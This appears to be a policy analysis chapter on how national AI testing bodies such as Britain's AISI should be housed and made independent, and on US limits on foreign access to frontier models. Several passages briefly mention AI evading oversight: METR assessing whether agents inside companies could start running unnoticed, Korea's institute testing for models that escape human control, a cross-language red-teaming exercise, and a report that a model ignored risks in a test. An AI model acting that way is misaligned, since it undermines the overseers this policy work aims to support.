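The comparison is strongest for the handling of findings. The AEC did not need its licensing powers to keep the Brookhaven estimates quiet, and managers at the Minerals Management Service changed their scientists' work before it reached the public. An AI ministry could do either. An advisory tester is more vulnerable than those agencies were in one respect. Because the AEC had to set rules for licences, it held public hearings where experts aired their doubts about reactor cooling and critics could question them. AISI makes no such rules, so if its parent softened a report, there would be no hearing where that might come out.

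There is no public evidence that a government has suppressed or altered a particular AI test result to protect adoption. The closest case is the halt to CAISI's reports on frontier models, but that applied to all such work, and the reported reason was the new security policy. Nothing comparable has come to light about AISI or the Japanese institute. But a case of suppression might not have surfaced yet. The Brookhaven estimates stayed hidden for about eight years, and the oldest AI testing body has existed for only three.

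## Could a university or research institute host it?

Nine universities set up a company to run Brookhaven, the laboratory whose accident estimates the Atomic Energy Commission withheld. The Commission paid for the work and decided what to publish, so the universities' habit of openness made no difference.

A university or research institute still appeals as a host to people who want to keep AI testing separate from ministers and from those who promote AI. Singapore, South Korea, Canada, India and France have all built at least part of their AI testing around universities or public laboratories. There is no public record of any of them testing a leading company's model before its release.

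### What a research host can and can't offer

Academics expect to choose their own questions and publish the answers, and their careers suffer if they don't. A university can employ people who would never join the civil service, such as a professor who wants to keep her students, but a government can borrow the same people. According to CFG, the British taskforce had hired the academics Yarin Gal and David Krueger as research leads by the time it published its first progress report, 81 days after it began.

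Universities find secrecy harder. Many doctoral students in computer science are foreign citizens who can't easily get security clearance, and a developer would worry about putting an unreleased model on a computing cluster that several departments share. A university can run a secure site if somebody pays for it. The University of California managed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1943 to 2006, but that was a guarded, federally funded site that had little in common with a campus.

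A professor also has no regular route to ministers. When she asks for access to an unreleased model, the company can refuse without worrying about how the government will respond.

Software security offers the best precedent for a university host. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself between computers, disrupted much of the early internet. The Pentagon's research agency then funded a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. People report unpublished software flaws to the centre, which warns the makers and normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not they have a fix. Companies have worked with it for decades although it can't fine them. But a company can't keep a flaw secret by shutting the centre out, because whoever reported the flaw already knows about it, whereas an AI developer can keep an untested model to itself.

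### Singapore and South Korea

In 2024 Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University, its AI safety institute. The university shares the job with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that also develops the digital economy. According to Singapore AISI's *About Us*, IMDA is responsible for policy and foreign partnerships, while the centre works with IMDA on technical matters. A S$50 million grant has paid for the whole centre since October 2022, including research on data sharing, so the amount for AI safety is unclear.

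Much of the institute's testing suits a university in a multilingual country. It worked with Canada to study whether AI models that mark other models' answers do so consistently across languages, and with South Korea to test whether AI agents could finish routine office tasks without leaking data. In 2026 it brought together participants from 14 countries to attack AI apps in English and regional languages. They found inconsistent security and weak protection in some languages, according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Testers in London or Washington might not think to look for these useful results, but finding them doesn't require an unreleased model.

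Singapore's government, not the university, negotiates with the companies. In June 2026 IMDA signed an agreement with Microsoft to explore ways to get access to frontier models for testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*. Anthropic signed a broader agreement with the digital ministry in October. It covers testing, but an Anthropic executive said it gives Singapore no priority access before commercial release, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*.

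South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large public laboratory. It began with eight ETRI staff and planned to grow to about 30, and its first director said it was not a regulator, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. Its brief is as serious as AISI's, since Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* covers models that could help make biological weapons or escape human oversight.

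Unlike AISI, the Korean institute has a statutory basis. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for an institute under the science minister to research safety risks, according to Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. But the Act hasn't given it early access to models. By August 2026 the institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, all after release, and the country had no legal or institutional channel for receiving a model sooner, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026).

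ETRI's scientific setting did not guarantee publication either. The AI safety institute kept most of its model evaluations private from its launch until June 2026, when it promised to release them gradually (이, 2026, *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*). By then it had published results for Kanana, a model from the Korean company Kakao. The science ministry told Money Today that governments rarely publish evaluations of commercial models and that Britain had published only two, both jointly with the United States. The ministry was wrong about Britain, which had also published its Mythos evaluation that spring.

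OpenAI signed an agreement with the Korean institute in June 2026, its fourth national partnership on AI security, according to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). The institute itself signed the agreement, at ETRI's Seoul office, building on an earlier one between OpenAI and the science ministry, according to 박's *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU* (2026). Seven weeks later, the ministry still had no pre-release test to report.

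### Canada, India and France

Canada's institute is only partly a research body. The industry department leads it, the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses, and CIFAR, a research charity, funds academics to study questions of their own. The federal budget gave the institute C$50 million over five years. Of that, C$27 million goes to the CIFAR programme, according to Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. The programme's directors chose to start with known and emerging risks, not the possibility that a far more intelligent AI could threaten human survival. A government that wanted that possibility studied would have to commission the work separately, which is a good reason to involve the Research Council.

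Canada's AI safety institute relied on a minister to get information from OpenAI. In February 2026 a woman shot dead eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had earlier banned her from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but hadn't told the police. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, met the company's chief executive in March and threatened action. He said in CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026) that the institute had all of OpenAI's "protocols" by April. He didn't mention access to an unreleased model.

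In January 2025 India announced its AI safety institute as a hub under the electronics and IT ministry, with universities and other partners doing the research. Projects under the same national AI programme include deepfake detection at two of the Indian Institutes of Technology. The programme's original budget set aside 204.6 million rupees, about $2.5 million at the time, for all its work on safe and trusted AI. Seven months before the announcement, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) had predicted that companies would support an Indian institute because national testing capacity could help counteract burdensome regulation. The institute doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of a frontier model.

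France tried to get the benefits of placing its institute under a security body without moving its scientists. It set up INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, in January 2025 but did not make it a separate legal entity. INESIA links the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, the cyber security agency ANSSI and a government team that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry steer it jointly. This gives the network staff with security clearance and a route to the prime minister, which a university would lack. But a company deciding whether to hand over a model may want to know which of the four members will hold it and who is responsible if it leaks.

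| Country | Funding | Staff | A published evaluation | Public evidence of pre-deployment access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | S$50 million for the whole host centre | Unconfirmed | Data leaks by AI agents, with South Korea | None |
| South Korea | Unconfirmed | About 30 planned | Kakao's Kanana | None; 42 models tested after release |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | Unconfirmed | AI markers across languages, with Singapore | None |
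| India | Unconfirmed for the institute | Unconfirmed | None known | None |
| France | Unconfirmed | Drawn from member bodies | Joint tests of AI agents with other institutes | None |

### Why Britain didn't use the Alan Turing Institute

Britain already had a national institute for AI, the Alan Turing Institute, when it set up its taskforce in 2023. Five universities and a research council had founded the institute in 2015, and it did defence and security research with government partners, including the intelligence agency GCHQ. So a lack of contact with the security agencies can't explain why the government didn't choose it to host the taskforce.

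Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, described it in September 2023 as a start-up inside government. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had asked him to build a research team that could evaluate risks at the frontier of AI, and Hogarth stressed speed and hiring people who had worked at the leading companies. He explained what the government wanted, but not what was wrong with the Turing. Because the Turing was a charity that answered to trustees and worked through a network of universities with their own priorities, Sunak could hardly have told it to drop its other work and test chatbots before a summit that November.

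Tony Blair's think tank argued in June 2023 that the Alan Turing Institute had not kept Britain at the cutting edge of AI. Critics complained that the institute had done little on large language models before ChatGPT made them famous. The complaint was a bit harsh, since hardly any university group could afford to train such models and nobody had given the institute that job. But a government that wanted to test the models quickly had reason to start with people who had built them.

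The Turing's later history also weakens the case that a research host would protect the body from ministers. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, who had also given AISI instructions by letter, wrote to the Turing's chair. He had no power to run the charity, but it depended on public money. He wanted it to concentrate on defence and national security, suggested changing its leadership and raised the possibility of reviewing its funding. Its chief executive announced her departure two months later.

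### What companies give academics

Some academics have had earlier access to AI models than any of the five institutes can show. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it hired about 50 outside experts, many of them from universities, to look for dangers in the model. One was Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, who used it to suggest a new nerve agent. But OpenAI picked the experts and set the terms, so an academic whose findings annoyed the company had no right to test the next model.

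Researchers without an invitation mostly use the same products as everyone else. Some companies offer them free credits, which reduce the cost but don't remove the safeguards. Testing can also break the terms of service. A researcher checking whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon has to ask it, and the company may suspend the account because it can't tell a researcher from a criminal.

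In March 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" in which a company would make two promises to people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. It would not sue them, and it would not close their accounts, perhaps with universities or other independent bodies vetting the testers first. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. The second promise matters more in practice because a company is far more likely to suspend an account than to sue, and a suspension can end a study immediately.

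In October 2024 the US Librarian of Congress refused to exempt AI safety and bias testing from the ban on bypassing digital locks, partly because researchers' main obstacles were companies' terms of service. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs schemes for reporting security flaws, published a standard promise to protect good-faith AI researchers, but it covers only those testing the systems of companies that adopt it.

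Critics of a safe harbour worry that criminals would pose as researchers. Vetting reduces that risk, but it also lets whoever does the vetting exclude people they find awkward. Even a perfect safe harbour would cover only models that researchers can already reach, so it wouldn't help a university get access to a model a month before launch.

### Is it the host or the country?

South Korea and Canada got access to Anthropic's Mythos in June 2026 through their cyber security bodies rather than their AI safety institutes, but this doesn't show that an institute's host matters. The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) received South Korea's access, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*. Canada's access ran through its national cyber security centre, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful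 Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). Anthropic gave both countries the model so that they could find holes in their own systems, two months after it had shown the model to its first partners, and not so that they could judge whether it was safe to release.

The access does suggest these countries have some leverage. When OpenAI brought its own restricted cyber model to Korea in May, an executive cited the country's chip industry and engineers and ranked it among the company's ten largest markets, according to The Korea Herald's *OpenAI brings GPT-5.5-Cyber to Korea in security push*. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*. Investors can't easily turn their stake into a right to inspect, though, because a fund that threatened Anthropic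 over access would put its own investment at risk.

But a government host doesn't guarantee access to models before release. Japan's institute is in a government agency and Australia's is in a ministry, and neither has a clear public record of testing a leading model before release. Canada's is under an industry department and has no power to compel access. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?*, written in 2024 before the institute opened, argued that it would need either that power or incentives to offer companies.

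American research bodies have had much better access to models. METR, which isn't part of any government, has tested models before release. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, which the University of California still helps to run. Companies are evidently willing to work with a research organisation that has the right skills or security and is in the United States.

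Skill may matter as much as nationality. Some developers told CFG that they chose the British institute because it did the best work. Singapore's digital minister said in October 2026 that her country's institute was still building its ability to evaluate advanced AI, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable*. A company gains little from giving an unreleased model to a team that is still learning how to test it, wherever that team is based.

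Weak access is therefore probably due more to the country and the strength of the team than to the host. The host makes some difference, mainly because a company has a defensible reason to refuse a university without a secure site.

South Korea could test this fairly easily. Its science ministry oversees both the institute at ETRI and KISA, the security agency. The ministry could ask OpenAI to give both the same unreleased model, with the same testers, security and publication rules. If only KISA got the model, the host would be the likely reason. If neither did, the ministry could make the same request to a developer that already lets AISI test its models, and offer to have British testers do the work. A refusal would then suggest that the country was the reason, because the company already trusted the testers.

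## What would a stand-alone body look like?

Ministries, standards agencies, regulators and universities all have other work, and any of them can put that work ahead of testing frontier models. A stand-alone body would have no parent organisation to do this. But somebody would still have to appoint its head and pay its staff, so it could be legally separate and still depend on a minister or on the companies it tests.

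### Four legal forms

An executive agency stays closest to ministers. It has its own chief executive and publishes its own accounts, but legally it is part of a department, which appoints the chief executive and sets the budget. Ministers can close it without asking Parliament, as they did with the UK Space Agency. This form would give AISI a more visible head but hardly any protection from ministers.

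An arm's-length body with its own statute is harder to close. A minister appoints the chair of ARIA, the research funding agency, and the government funds it, but ministers can't dissolve it by regulations until February 2032, ten years after its founding act passed. Closing it earlier would take a new act. Parliament can build in more protection. For example, the Chancellor needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility, whose economic forecasts chancellors often dislike. But a statute doesn't necessarily make a body open, and ARIA's exempts it from freedom of information requests.

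An independent commission is even further removed from ministers. The House of Commons votes on who sits on the Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections, and a committee chaired by the Speaker examines its budget. But a 2022 act let ministers write a statement of priorities that the Commission must take into account. A government with a majority can change the terms of any statutory body if it is willing to defend the change in Parliament.

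A private evaluator with a public licence is a firm or charity that chooses its own head. The government controls it only by granting or withdrawing the licence. No minister can abolish the evaluator, but losing the licence might put it out of business.

| Legal form | Who appoints the head | Who pays | Who can abolish it | British example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agency | Department | Mostly the department; some also charge fees | Ministers | MHRA |
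| Arm's-length body with a statute | Usually a minister, sometimes with MPs' consent | Government | Parliament, or ministers if the act lets them | ARIA |
| Independent commission | Parliament | Parliament | Parliament | Electoral Commission |
| Licensed private evaluator | Its own board | Usually the companies it checks | Its owners, though a regulator can withdraw the licence | Approved bodies for medical devices |

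### What British politicians have proposed

Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer and engineer, wants AISI to be established in statute. He told the House of Lords on 4 June 2026 that a future government with President Trump's view of AI could repurpose AISI or close it "overnight" (Hansard, 2026). He had proposed a private member's bill to make AISI an independent body that would test advanced models before and after release and advise the government and Parliament. The bill failed to win a place in the ballot for debating time.

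The functions he listed did not include a power to demand a model. He left ministers to decide whether to ban one. They would act on AISI's advice and could use "Henry VIII powers", which let them change an act of Parliament by regulations. His bill would therefore have protected AISI's existence without giving it much more power over companies.

He was speaking in a short debate on a question from Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, about the case for an AI bill that covers every sector. Holmes first introduced his own bill in 2023. He writes in *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation* that it would set up an AI Authority to coordinate the existing regulators, find gaps between them and monitor systemic risks. It would also write principles such as safety and transparency into law. His summary mentions no powers for AISI, so the bill would create a second body beside it with a much broader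 and less technical job.

Several peers objected to a single regulator. Lord Markham thought no one body could act across health, defence, education and the media. Lord Young of Acton argued that more rules would favour large companies with compliance departments. But Lord Harper, who also opposed a single regulator, praised AISI as the thing Britain was doing well. These two views are consistent because AISI could become independent while the regulators stay separate.

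The minister, Baroness Lloyd, said she was proud of AISI and promised it the funding it needed, but defended regulation at the point of use. Holmes then asked her the right question for frontier models, which was what happens in a field with no competent regulator.

In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. That regulator would be the strongest body in any of these proposals, but it need not be AISI. It could hire AISI to run tests, build a rival team, or absorb AISI, which would then no longer stand alone.

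The petition *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (Parallel Parliament, 2025) came closest to giving AISI itself the power to stop a release. It would have AISI evaluate models before release, block those that pose a threat, and put teams inside other regulators. At an early count it had 15 of the 10,000 signatures needed for a government response.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress used to limit the president's control over a body by making it a commission, whose members came from both parties and served fixed terms. The president could dismiss them only for a cause such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended that protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and probably for those of dozens of similar bodies.

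The Court ruled 6–3 in Trump v. Slaughter that the president can dismiss the FTC's commissioners at will. It overruled Humphrey's Executor, the 1935 case that had let Congress restrict such dismissals. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who uses it must answer to him and he must be able to remove them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists three things the Court counts as using executive power: making binding rules about private conduct, deciding cases in-house and suing in the government's name.

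An AI commission that could demand a model from OpenAI and fine the company for refusing would almost certainly fall under the Slaughter ruling. A commission that only tested models companies volunteered might not, but the Court declined to define the limits of executive power. Before Slaughter, the Court recognised an exception for expert bodies with little executive power, but that exception came from Humphrey's Executor, and the Court has now overruled what was left of that case. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Roberts accepted that not every office created by Congress has executive power, but his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve.

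In a separate case on the same day, the Federal Reserve kept its protection from dismissal because of its "distinct historical tradition". A new AI body would have no such tradition, so the powers that would make it an effective tester would also expose its members to dismissal. Even if Congress left those powers out, the members might still be exposed.

Congress can still set rules for how a commission makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present before a commission can act, or a supermajority vote that needs support from the minority party. In a testing body, however, a president could dismiss enough members to leave too few to approve a report, and a supermajority rule would let a minority block one. A safer rule would require the body to publish its reports by a fixed date unless a supermajority votes to withhold something.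 The president could still dismiss the members, but their successors would have the same duty to publish.

Congress could also put the tester in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending and whose head the president can't dismiss. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove can't carry out the laws, so a tester there could report on models but not punish anyone.

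### A board that can't give orders

The best American model for an AI tester may be the National Transportation Safety Board. Congress created the Board in 1967 and attached it to the new Department of Transportation for money and administration. In 1974 Congress passed a law to separate them entirely, because the Board might have to criticise the department. The Board later criticised the FAA, which is part of the department, over the ValuJet crash.

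The National Transportation Safety Board has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. Congress funds it. After a crash, the Board takes charge of the wreckage, and it can compel witnesses and documents. It then publishes the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't order an airline or the FAA to make them.

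By law, the transportation secretary must respond within 90 days to each recommendation the Board sends the department, and give reasons for any refusal. The Board has reported that recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations. That figure is impressive, although it counts easy recommendations as much as costly ones. Adoption can also be slow, as when the FAA took until 1998 to require the cargo-hold smoke detectors that the Board had recommended after a fire in 1988.

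An AI version of the Board could investigate incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, with a right to see the developer's logs. Pre-deployment testing is harder to fit into this model, because the tester asks for a company's most valuable secret before anything has happened. The Board arrives after a crash, when everyone agrees that something went wrong and the company can't easily refuse to cooperate. The Board also depends on the industry's knowledge, since it invites manufacturers and airlines to supply engineers to its investigations.

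Even members of this body are not safe from dismissal by the president. Trump dismissed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown sued. The Board might fall outside the Slaughter ruling because it mostly investigates and advises. But it also hears appeals from pilots who have lost their licences, and the Court considers deciding cases an executive function.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR, a research institute in Berkeley, is independent of every government. It is funded by donations and, according to its *Featured Research*, takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and let it use their models for free. Its founders didn't need to wait for a law to set it up, and it can study whatever its donors will support. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whole companies instead of single models. It assessed whether AI agents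 working inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start running on their own without anyone knowing. METR designed the exercise to be repeated whether or not a company is about to release a model.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-level access, and OpenAI promised something similar. Anthropic announced the terms in October. The syndicated NDTV report *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

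Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity charity, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The evaluators are supposed to own no shares in Anthropic and take no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

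METR's other work at Anthropic shows that such a tester can see a great deal but may be unable to prove much of it to others. On 5 November it published a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The project was separate from the September promise and had begun before it. METR found that the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

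Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a serious reason, since a faster race is one of the dangers METR was studying, but a company would also give it if the details merely helped its competitors.

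The Commons business committee asked to see the missing evidence. White (2026), writing for Anthropic on 4 December, declined to provide the full report or the omitted information. So British MPs have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, and a public tester in their own country has no right to check it for them.

METR has been willing to disagree with a company it reviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This doesn't prove that METR would publish something that could delay a release, but a captive evaluator would probably not have raised that possibility about the threshold.

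Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where supervisors work permanently inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank supervisors have authority that METR lacks, because they work for the state and a bank can't remove them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, and argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the company. METR had itself disclosed those ties, including a shared research centre where some AI company employees work. Gyges is right about the authority, but the social ties are harder to avoid, since AISI also hires from AI companies.

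### Who hires the auditor?

Several American proposals would make outside checks more formal. Under California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, the state would have licensed private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm their models caused. AB 1405, a California bill from the same year, would have set up a public register of AI auditors with rules against conflicts of interest. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025. Illinois's SB 315 also relies on outside audits, and so does the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

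| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic provides access and equipment |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | OpenAI | Unconfirmed |
| California SB 813 | Developer, from bodies the state has licensed | Developer |
| California AB 1405 | Developer, from registered auditors | Developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer, as is usual with audits | Developer, as is usual with audits |
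| White House accord | Developer | Developer |

In every row of the table, the company picks its examiner. A licence or register can exclude incompetent auditors, but the rest still compete for clients, and a company may prefer whichever is easiest to satisfy. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate bundles of mortgages and could take their business to another agency. Many of the bundles got top ratings and soon collapsed.

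There is good evidence that changing who hires the auditor helps. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. From 2009, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment with the state regulator, covering 473 factories. For about half of them, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some of the readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so these results can't be attributed to the new source of pay alone.

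An AI law could copy this by charging developers a levy and letting a public body assign the evaluators. The auditors in Gujarat also had a numerical legal limit to measure against, which would be harder to copy. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the talk of auditing AI companies has run ahead of the science. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, and companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could check. She wants the evidence to be public so that many researchers can debate it. Until there are standards, an auditor's certificate mostly records one team's opinion, so the choice of team matters even more.

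### The ARIA chair's new job

ARIA's statute and independent board didn't prevent close ties to companies. Its founding chair, Matt Clifford, who had also helped build the taskforce that became AISI, announced on 2 September 2026 that he was joining Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to stay on as ARIA's chair.

Officials had known since 31 July, according to the science minister's letter to MPs (McDonald, 2026). They assessed the conflict of interest and decided in August that Clifford could stay if he withdrew from decisions that might benefit Anthropic. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that ARIA was also an Anthropic customer, with a commercial licence. Anthropic said Clifford had no part in ARIA's commercial discussions with it, and nobody has alleged that he did anything improper.

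The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (2026) asked the government whether any conflict would be too large to manage by recusal. Clifford decided to resign two days later, on 6 September, and agreed to stay until 6 November while the department looked for a successor. During those two months, ARIA could not form new partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald ordered a review of the department's rules but did not say which conflicts recusal couldn't handle.

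Recusal was workable at ARIA, which funds everything from neurotechnology to climate science, but it would hardly work at a frontier AI safety body. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, so a chair who had to leave the room whenever Anthropic came up would miss a large part of the work. In Clifford's case, Parliament complained that the department had been too relaxed, and the pressure that ended the arrangement came through MPs who could question a minister about it. A body with no minister would need some other route for such complaints. Its statute could ban the head and board from working for a developer or owning its shares, and make them wait a year or two after leaving before they took such a job.

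### Access, speed and influence

The most practical objection to a stand-alone body is that companies might ignore it. AISI got its access back in the autumn of 2026 after a minister lobbied Washington, and an independent chair would have had less to bargain with. METR's access to Anthropic weakens this objection, since METR has no minister, yet six of its staff have desks there. But METR got in because Anthropic wanted it there, and a company's consent is a poor basis for a public body's access. A statute could instead give the body the power to demand models. Ministers could also keep lobbying for a body they no longer ran, though they might try less hard if it had just embarrassed them.

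Legislation is slow. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the British government promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. Almost two years later, Lord Watson, a Labour peer, complained in the June debate that there were still none. Lord Harper worried that an AI law would be as slow as the Online Safety Act, with Parliament "still talking about the legislation in seven years' time".

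A bill that only set up the tester could move much faster. The ARIA bill, for example, entered Parliament in March 2021 and became law the following February. AISI could keep working in the meantime, and Parliament could leave the question of who should be able to block a model to a second bill. If the statute defined the tester's remit too narrowly, Parliament might have to amend it before the tester could study a new danger. It could avoid this by giving the tester a duty to examine serious risks from advanced AI without listing those risks.

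A stand-alone body's distance from ministers could also leave it out of decisions. It could write to the Prime Minister as quickly as AISI did in November, but he might attend first to advice from officials he saw every day. A rule like the American one on transport recommendations could partly address this. If ministers had to reply publicly to each serious finding within, say, 30 days, they could still reject it, but someone in government would have to read it and give reasons in writing.

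## How much does placement matter when the companies are foreign?

A statute can oblige ministers to respond to the tester's findings, but the tester can't assess a model it has never seen. Britain's tester depends on American companies for access to the most capable closed models. Even London-based Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet in California. In 2026 the US government twice limited what these companies could share abroad.

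### The June restriction

Anthropic released two models in June 2026: Mythos 5, for selected organisations, and Fable 5, much the same model with more guardrails. Within days, a "rare" directive from the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw both, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The directive's export controls barred the company from letting foreign nationals use the models, as Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) explains. On 16 June a member of the House of Lords said Anthropic had been given less than 90 minutes to comply. The minister agreed with another peer that the models were unavailable worldwide, even to Americans, according to Parallel Parliament. This may be because an online service can't easily check every user's citizenship.

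The executive order President Trump had signed earlier that month relied on companies' cooperation, but export law lets officials forbid a company to supply foreigners. It can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even if both people are in California.

Two weeks into the ban, the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). By 30 June it had lifted the controls. Fable 5 could go on wider release, while Mythos 5 returned only to a limited group of approved American organisations, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

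Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly recorded that Anthropic had promised in return to look for security risks in the models and fix them, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. In August two unnamed people told the broadcaster CNBC that the government was now deciding who got the companies' restricted models. The White House said participation was voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

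AISI lost little in June, because it had tested both Anthropic models before their launch. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that AISI was also able to test Mythos 5 while the model was restricted to selected American organisations. That makes it harder to explain why AISI didn't get the next version.

### September and October

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". It added that it was working with the US government to expand access to domestic and foreign partners as quickly as possible.

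AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He wrote that no organisation outside the United States had the model, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to Mint, he also wrote that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test a range of models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". This implies that AISI can miss some models as long as it sees the ones that advance the field. That is a reasonable way to use scarce staff, but AISI can't tell whether a model it hasn't seen is a big advance.

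On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). That is hard to reconcile with AISI's access to Mythos 5 and Astra, unless American testers had already finished with those models. If they had, the policy delayed Britain's access but did not prevent it.

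The report appeared two days after Prime Minister Andy Burnham met Trump in New York. On that trip, Burnham proposed a single set of global standards and a leading international role for AISI. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request and that AISI would again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

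### What is confirmed

| 2026 | Event | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| June | US controls on foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| September | No organisation outside the US has Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic; AISI's director |
| 24 September | Report of a White House request to withhold new models from AISI | Unnamed American and British officials |
| 11 October | Report that the White House has reversed the request | Nobody on the record |
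| 12 October | AISI is testing Gemini 4 Argon and other new models | Narayan |
| 1 December | AISI has tested GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI |

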